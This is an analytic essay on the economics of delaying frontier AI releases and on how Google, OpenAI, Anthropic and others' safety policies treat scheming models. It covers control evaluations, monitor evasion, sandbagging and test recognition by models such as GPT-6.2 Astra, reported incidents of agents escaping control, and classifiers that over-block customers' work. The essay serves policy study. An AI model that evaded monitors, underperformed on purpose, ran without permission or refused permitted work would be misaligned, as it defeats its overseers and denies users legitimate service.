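Anthropic's recent results suggest what falling behind costs. Its quarterly revenue grew by about $6.9 billion in the June quarter but only $5.4 billion in the September quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with rivals', although he mentions claims that demand is also seasonal. If the weaker models caused the whole slowdown, and growth would otherwise have continued at the June quarter's pace, falling behind cost Anthropic about $2 billion a month in annualised revenue growth, half the figure in the illustration. Sales still grew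 strongly, so customers evidently don't leave as soon as another company has a better model.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months, but argues that customers switch more slowly because they have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software. Slow switching protects a developer that already has customers, but it makes delay more expensive for one still trying to win them, because a customer who signs with a rival during the two-month delay will be just as slow to leave that rival.

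Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a late model can earn. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that they can hold down other developers' prices without winning much of the market. Meta released a frontier model called Muse Wonder in 2026 and three days later gave away the weights of another, Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. A developer can charge the most for a new model while no free model does the same work, and a delay shortens that period. It is hard to say how long the period lasts. PitchBook's analysts think open models are narrowing the gap on benchmarks but don't match the integration with business systems that large customers want.

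Withholding models may also slow competitors. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the gap between public models and those inside the leading companies is widening, which makes it harder for open-weight developers to catch up. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* reported his remarks in August. If he is right, a developer that withholds a model but uses it internally gains a longer lead over these competitors, which partly makes up for the lost sales.

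### Waiting alone and waiting together

A company that waits alone can lose customers to its competitors, so its loss in the illustration is likely to be nearer $7.3 billion than $0.7 billion. If all its main competitors wait for the same two months, no customer can switch to a newer model, and much of the demand should remain afterwards. Each developer's loss should then be nearer $0.7 billion, though that figure is the optimistic end of the range because some customers will settle for an open-weight model from a company outside the agreement. This difference of up to tenfold largely explains why companies that won't stop alone support common limits.

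OpenAI wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to acknowledge the change publicly. One company's release can therefore make it easier for another to relax its standards.

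Anthropic has accepted some of the cost of delaying unilaterally. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. That is about 2% of its workforce. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

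If the six-week pause delayed the release by the full six weeks, the loss in the illustration would be $5.2 billion. The real loss may be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which should make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It could also be larger, since Amodei says he will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's October filing that it would not pace itself without the rest of the industry, but the pause suggests he was at least partly wrong.

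### What the safeguards cost

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much computing it uses to monitor for scheming, how often its monitors raise false alarms in ordinary use, or how much legitimate work its restrictions block. OpenAI told Axios in November that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, but did not say by how much. The table therefore applies invented assumptions to the model that would earn $24 billion in its first year.

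| Measure | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model all year | No sales | $24 billion |
| Releasing it two months late | Sales never catch up | $7.3 billion |
| Staged release | Half the customers wait two months | $3.7 billion |
| Automated monitors | 5% as much computing as the model uses | $700 million |
| Wrongly blocked work | 1% of paid use | $240 million |
| Human reviewers | 1,000 alerts a day, 15 minutes each | $9 million |

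The estimate of the monitors' cost is based on the model needing about $14 billion of computing, in line with Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing. Reviewing takes 250 hours a day, seven days a week, which requires about 45 people at $200,000 a year each.

On these assumptions, delay costs far more than monitoring. A week's delay would cost about $900 million, and the developer could double its monitors for less. A company that cuts monitoring to save money but takes two months to approve a model would probably save more by speeding up approvals. But faster approvals could miss problems if they leave less time for useful tests.

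The cost of blocked work is the least certain figure in the table. Patel complains that the leading companies, to reassure regulators, have fitted their models with over-aggressive classifiers (software that detects forbidden requests) that severely limit what customers can do. He gives no number in the remarks that 华尔街见闻 carried, and such classifiers probably guard more against misuse than against scheming. If safeguards blocked 10% of paid use, the developer would lose $2.4 billion, even before any customers left.

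Outside evaluation takes up skilled people's time too. According to ITPro, OpenAI's new evaluators can have discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. For a company short of such people, their time may matter more than the evaluators' fees.

### When safeguards fail

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are and stonewalled the investigation, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

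California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, but a court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total.

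The other remedies pose a greater financial risk to OpenAI. California is also asking for court orders that would make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and prohibit further violations. In the illustration, an order that incidentally delayed a major release by two months would cost about $7 billion. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) describes an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. The inquiry was made public on 30 September and covers Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had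 announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could lead to substantial costs and changes to the design of its models.

The consequences may extend beyond the United States. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to care about its rivals' safeguards. But because competitors share the losses from an incident, the company at fault bears only part of them.

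### Who pays

A developer that withholds a model bears much of the cost itself through lost sales. Its customers lose whatever the model would have been worth to them above its price. If they can buy something similar from a rival, they lose little, and the rival gains much of the revenue the developer gave up. A developer that deploys under safeguards pays for monitors and reviewers, while its customers face delays, refusals and perhaps higher prices.

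Serious harm would fall mostly on people other than the developer. Anthropic admits in its IPO filing that even the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company's cash and short-term investments at the end of June would have covered about 13% of the $1,000 billion harm in the earlier invented example. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so victims and taxpayers would have to absorb most of the rest.

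Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models caused damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Civil liability should make a company careful about harms it could just about afford to pay for. It does less to prevent larger harms, because a company that a $200 billion judgment would bankrupt would lose nothing more from a $1 trillion one. Criminal charges might worry executives more, since they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

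The split between private and public costs can decide whether a developer waits. Suppose two more months of work would raise the share of harm that safeguards prevent from 80% to 90%. In the earlier example, this saves the developer an expected $500 million, because it bears a tenth of the harm. Waiting alone costs it $7.3 billion in revenue, or about $3 billion if it can avoid the computing bills, so it releases the model now. If its competitors also had to wait and customers came back at once, the delay would cost it $700 million, or less than $300 million without the computing bills. At the lower figure, it would wait even if it cared only about its own money.

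## What developers' published policies require

In most AI developers' policies on dangerous capabilities, the developer names a capability, decides what level of it would be a concern, tests new models and lists precautions for any model that reaches that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early edition of which compared three developers' policies, notes that the policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the precautions fall short.

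The early policies mainly addressed people misusing models. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, criticised the policies for ignoring scheming during internal use. A company could have kept every promise in its policy while a scheming agent rewrote the permissions on the company's servers. Google and OpenAI have since added scheming to their policies, but neither company promises to withhold a model because it can scheme.

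### Google's two levels

Google DeepMind added scheming to version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the risk "deceptive alignment" but uses the term broadly, for any AI system that purposefully undermines human control, whether or not it behaved well in training. The framework has two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal.

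Level 1 is the threshold for stealth and situational awareness described earlier, and its wording is nearly unchanged in the 2026 version. The precaution at this level is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought in high-stakes deployments. The coding agent could get its new permissions past a routine check at Level 1, but its reasoning would probably reveal what it was doing. A model reaches Level 2 when it might undermine control even while Google monitors its outputs and written reasoning. At that level, the coding agent's reasoning might look like ordinary maintenance.

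Google ties the levels to two safety cases. Below Level 1, the developer argues that the model couldn't substantially undermine human control. Above it, the developer argues that its monitoring would catch the model, and must support this claim with a control evaluation. Once the monitoring can no longer pass such an evaluation, the model counts as Level 2.

Whether a model is at Level 2 therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. If Google built a better monitor, an unchanged model could drop back to Level 1. The definition also makes it easy to miss that a model has reached Level 2. If the people playing the model overlook an approach that the model would find, the monitor passes and the model is still classified as Level 1.

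Version 2.0 says very little about what Google would do with a model at Level 2, and lists the mitigation as "future work". Under a general rule for any model whose risks may be too great for the available precautions, Google's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Google could use this rule to impose a deployment bar that can later be lifted, but it hasn't promised to.

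Google sets an alert threshold far enough below each level that a model should trigger the alert in one round of tests before it can reach the level by the next. Internal committees, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, then review and approve a plan. If a model at one of the levels poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, Google aims to tell the appropriate government authorities.

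Google's rules are firmer on misuse than on scheming. A committee has to accept a safety case before a model with dangerous abilities goes on general release. In 2025, Google expected to adopt a similar process for scheming at a later date. Even the misuse rule has a sizeable exception. Google defines general release as public availability without significant restrictions, so the rule doesn't cover a model offered only to selected customers. Google also says that whether it adopts the framework as a whole may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols.

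Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, extended safety-case review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This helps address the risk of scheming, since such models would work on the developer's own systems, but the review is triggered by a model's research ability rather than its ability to scheme.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

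OpenAI's main policy is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys such a model.

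A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI needs safeguards while developing such a model, whether or not it plans to release it. In all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Scheming isn't one of the three abilities OpenAI tracks. The company tracks an ability only if it can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Abilities that don't yet meet these tests, or that matter mainly because they could defeat other safeguards, go on a second list of "research categories". Three of these are directly relevant to scheming.

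| Research category | What OpenAI might do |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Use tests that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Undermining safeguards: deceiving overseers, colluding with monitors or sabotaging the safeguards | Require safeguards that hold up against whatever OpenAI has found, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |

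The response to sandbagging is sensible. If a model scores 40 out of 100 on a hacking test and might be hiding another 20 points, OpenAI would treat the score as 60. But OpenAI labels all three responses "potential", so they are weaker than its rules for the tracked categories. Two of the three also apply only if the model is dangerous in some other way, so a model that was excellent at deceiving its overseers but below High in all three tracked categories would trigger neither.

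OpenAI's framework addresses misaligned models by listing five claims the company could make about a model: that it can't carry out the harm by itself, that it has good values, that it follows instructions reliably, that oversight would catch it, or that the system around it prevents it from doing harm. These are close to the four arguments of Balesni and colleagues, but OpenAI gives the alignment claims the same standing as the others. The claim about values rests partly on the model having shown few signs of "deception or scheming", which would also be true of a capable schemer.

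Under OpenAI's policy, only a High rating for cybersecurity explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking might break the monitoring and confinement that the company relies on to manage every other risk. A High rating for self-improvement requires only stronger security controls, although the general rule requiring sufficient safeguards before deployment still applies.

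A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders assesses the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend different conditions or better safeguards. None of these three standard options is to refuse deployment outright, and the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It also considers the risk from models that other companies have already deployed. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. If a rival releases a model less carefully, OpenAI can relax its own safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

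### What the law adds

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new document is both the published framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires and a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

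The legal document covers much smaller disasters. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It considers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, and here OpenAI does describe levels of scheming capability.

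| Tier | General ability | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable at complex tasks, but short of human experts | Deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Broadly equal to a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection by a variety of methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
| 3 | Better than the best experts at most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out its evading human control |

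OpenAI's Tier 3 resembles Google's Level 2 but combines stealth with general ability. A model that could fool every monitor but was mediocre at managing long projects wouldn't fit clearly into Tier 2 or Tier 3. For a deployment decision, the ability to fool monitors should probably count by itself, since such a model could still corrupt a database.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and attaches no specific response to any of them. Its general rule is that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence, a practice that would matter a great deal for scheming.

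The two legal regimes account for much of this content. According to CIO Dive, California requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the EU code makes them responsible for reducing the risk of harm and for technical documentation that EU officials can review. The California law also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. This is probably why OpenAI's document covers internal use only for risks of that kind.

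California law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes but sets no level of scheming capability at which a model must stay out of use. Under the EU code, developers are expected to define an acceptable level of risk and keep a model off the market if its risk exceeds that level. A developer that sets a strict limit therefore takes on a heavier duty than one that sets a loose limit, which gives developers an incentive to set loose limits.

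### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Read strictly, its framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused the activities that didn't meet its tighter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The rating was provisional at that point, so a partial pause was defensible.

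On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered the original version, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI was also adding safeguards earlier in development and using more computing power to understand how its models reason and act, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that work on Astra stayed paused until OpenAI had moved it to the stricter set-up.

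Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. The earlier illustration of a model that earns $24 billion in its first year was based on 5%, or $700 million. At 20%, monitoring would cost $2.8 billion, still much less than the $7.3 billion cost of a two-month delay.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical and described the safeguards it required. OpenAI began releasing the model that month. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It doesn't appear to have published a rewritten version, and in November it was still rating new models by the old levels.

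OpenAI's framework calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI followed this rule depends on what "specified" means, since a blog post can specify safeguards and nobody outside the company had to agree that they were adequate. The rule was the closest thing in OpenAI's policy to a bar on deployment, and OpenAI lifted it by writing the missing standard itself. The safeguards may well have been good, but the episode shows how quickly a bar on deployment can become a trigger for safeguards when the same company writes the condition and decides whether it has met it.

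OpenAI has also tightened its practice outside the framework. In September 2026 it published the guidelines on safety cases described earlier. On 18 November it outlined a three-stage process of research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

The review before internal deployment may matter most for scheming. During research, the coding agent would have no live internet access. Once it passed the review, OpenAI's staff could give it access to the internet, their Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, along with monitoring and limits on the system. The review is a more general check on internal use than anything in the 2025 framework. But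 OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and it doesn't state the threshold for passing the safety review.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra, but not Sol, also rates High for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released publicly.

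A model rated High for self-improvement helps OpenAI about as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant reads research code, runs experiments and reports the results, so it has much of the access a scheming model would want. Yet the framework's specific requirement at this level is to protect the model from theft. The table of thresholds explicitly required OpenAI to protect its internal systems from Astra itself only because Astra is also good at hacking.

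OpenAI went further than its table. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes two dangers from the system card. A model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test results or misleading researchers about experiments, and this "may look like ordinary work". It could also obtain passwords or model weights and run without permission. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misalignment and strengthening model containment during training and testing.

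The same system card contains the findings on test recognition and monitor evasion described earlier. These results might have kept the model off the market under a strict deployment standard, but under the Preparedness Framework they were reasons to ask for better tests and safeguards.

They also complicate Astra's other ratings. The model did slightly worse than before on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra detected it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. Differences between the tests could also explain the gap. But sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is one of OpenAI's research categories, and the cautious response would be to assume that the higher results are more accurate. OpenAI has begun preparing for a Critical rating in biology by analysing four scenarios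 in detail, but it kept the rating at High.

OpenAI sells the model widely, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price per token 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. The strictest limits on access concern hacking. Only a small group of separately approved users gets a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Mowshowitz writes that the extra monitoring and alignment checks are "not nothing", but he doesn't expect they would be enough when it mattered most.

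Nothing public shows that the release broke OpenAI's policy. The policy allows OpenAI to release a model that is better than its predecessor at recognising tests and evading monitors, provided that OpenAI's leadership thinks the safeguards have kept up.

### Anthropic after the pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, came much closer to barring deployment. The company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran the safeguards the policy required. By 2025 the policy also covered misaligned models. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a requirement to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. The requirement applied to models that reached a threshold for automating AI research. High-risk cases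 went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The reasoning is the familiar argument against one developer withholding a model when others do not. Leads at the frontier usually last only weeks, so if a significant lead means several months, Anthropic will seldom have one and so will seldom meet the condition for pausing.

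The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports like the one from August 2026. A Risk Report assesses whether the models in use are safe enough, given their abilities, conduct and safeguards. The claim about covert capabilities covers scheming capability. Much of the argument depends on that claim, so it partly serves as a threshold.

A Risk Report does only part of what a threshold does. With a threshold, the developer knows in advance what to do when a model crosses it, whereas in a Risk Report Anthropic can weigh the same finding against everything else it knows. Anthropic kept its models in use after raising its risk rating in August, and it is hard to tell what rating would have led it to take them out of use.

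Risk Reports are better than a bar in one respect: they give a developer less reason to avoid finding bad news. Anthropic's reports contain a lot of bad news, and METR has been able to dispute parts of them. The reports inform outsiders well but put little pressure on a company that disagrees with its critics.

A developer can also show restraint under a policy that leaves it this much discretion. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay nine months after dropping the pledge. Under the old pledge, outsiders would have known in advance when to expect such a delay, whereas now they learn of it when Amodei announces it.

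### Other developers

Scheming gets less attention in most other developers' policies. The table covers documents from 2025, and companies revise these often.

| Developer and date | Closest threshold to scheming | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | None; the thresholds cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | No release at the High level unless Meta reduces the risk; development stops at Critical |
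| xAI, August 2025 | How often a model lies under pressure in a test of honesty | The model must lie less than half the time to be deployed |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Advanced autonomy | Microsoft pauses if it can't reduce the risk enough |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Ability to automate AI research | No deployment without adequate safeguards |

Meta's rule is a ban that can be lifted, but it covers dangers other than scheming. It may have influenced other companies, since OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which abilities to track.

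xAI's rule is the only one in the table that judges a model by its conduct, and it is far too weak. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. A stricter limit would still have trouble with scheming, because a model that recognised the test could simply tell the truth.

### Internal use since 2024

Stein-Perlman's criticism no longer holds in its original form. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he welcomed the April 2025 revision's prominent treatment of misalignment during internal use and called it much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment. Since then, Google has extended safety-case review to some internal deployments, California has required large developers to address internal use, and OpenAI has introduced its review before staff can use a new model. Anthropic's Risk Report treats internal use as the main source of danger from misalignment.

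His other objections from 2025 are less dated. He thought OpenAI's proposed safeguards against misaligned models were inadequate, and he pointed out that only the cybersecurity category required them. He also complained that OpenAI didn't say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's practice has improved since then, but its category table still requires these safeguards only for cybersecurity, and the company still hasn't said how much assurance they must provide.

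A developer could answer the rest of his criticism by stating what a model above the threshold may do inside the company. For example, it might let the coding agent write ordinary software but bar it from the code that trains or monitors other models until the monitoring passes a control evaluation run by outsiders. None of the policies described here has a rule that specific about scheming.

### Bars, triggers and discretion

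The table gives each large developer's answers to the main questions about a policy on scheming.

| Question | Google (version 2.0 of 2025, with later changes) | OpenAI (frameworks of April 2025 and May 2026) | Anthropic (version 3, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is scheming capability a threshold? | Yes | Only in exploratory tiers | Risk Reports assess it as part of a wider argument |
| What follows? | Monitoring of the chain of thought | No specific response; safeguards must allow for it if the model is dangerous in other ways | Anthropic reconsiders the overall risk |
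| Does the policy cover internal use? | Partly | Partly, with a wider review in practice since 2026 | Yes |
| When is the model withheld? | Possibly, if safeguards fall short | If the remaining risk is unacceptable | When Anthropic judges it right, allowing for competitors |
| Who decides? | Google's own committees | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by the board | Anthropic, with outside reviewers advising |

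Google and OpenAI lean towards requiring specific safeguards once a model reaches a given ability. Google's policy is the clearest because it names both the ability and the matching safeguard. OpenAI has the strictest written rule, which requires a halt at the Critical level, but that rule covers abilities other than scheming, and OpenAI has already shown that it can meet the rule's condition quickly. Anthropic leans towards a broad judgement that gives conduct a lot of weight, and it leaves itself the most freedom.

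All three policies leave the hardest decision to words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable". In the earlier invented example, the decision depended on whether safeguards work 80% or 90% of the time, but a developer could call the risk acceptable in either case without contradicting its policy. Outsiders would have trouble objecting, partly because, as Mowshowitz points out, none of OpenAI's four new evaluators will check whether the company keeps its commitments.

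Google could make its second level a real bar to deployment by adding one sentence stating that a model at Level 2 will not be used inside or outside the company until monitoring passes a control evaluation again. An outside evaluator could run that evaluation, but Google would still need to specify how many attempts the evaluator must make, how skilled its testers must be and how many misses count as a failure.
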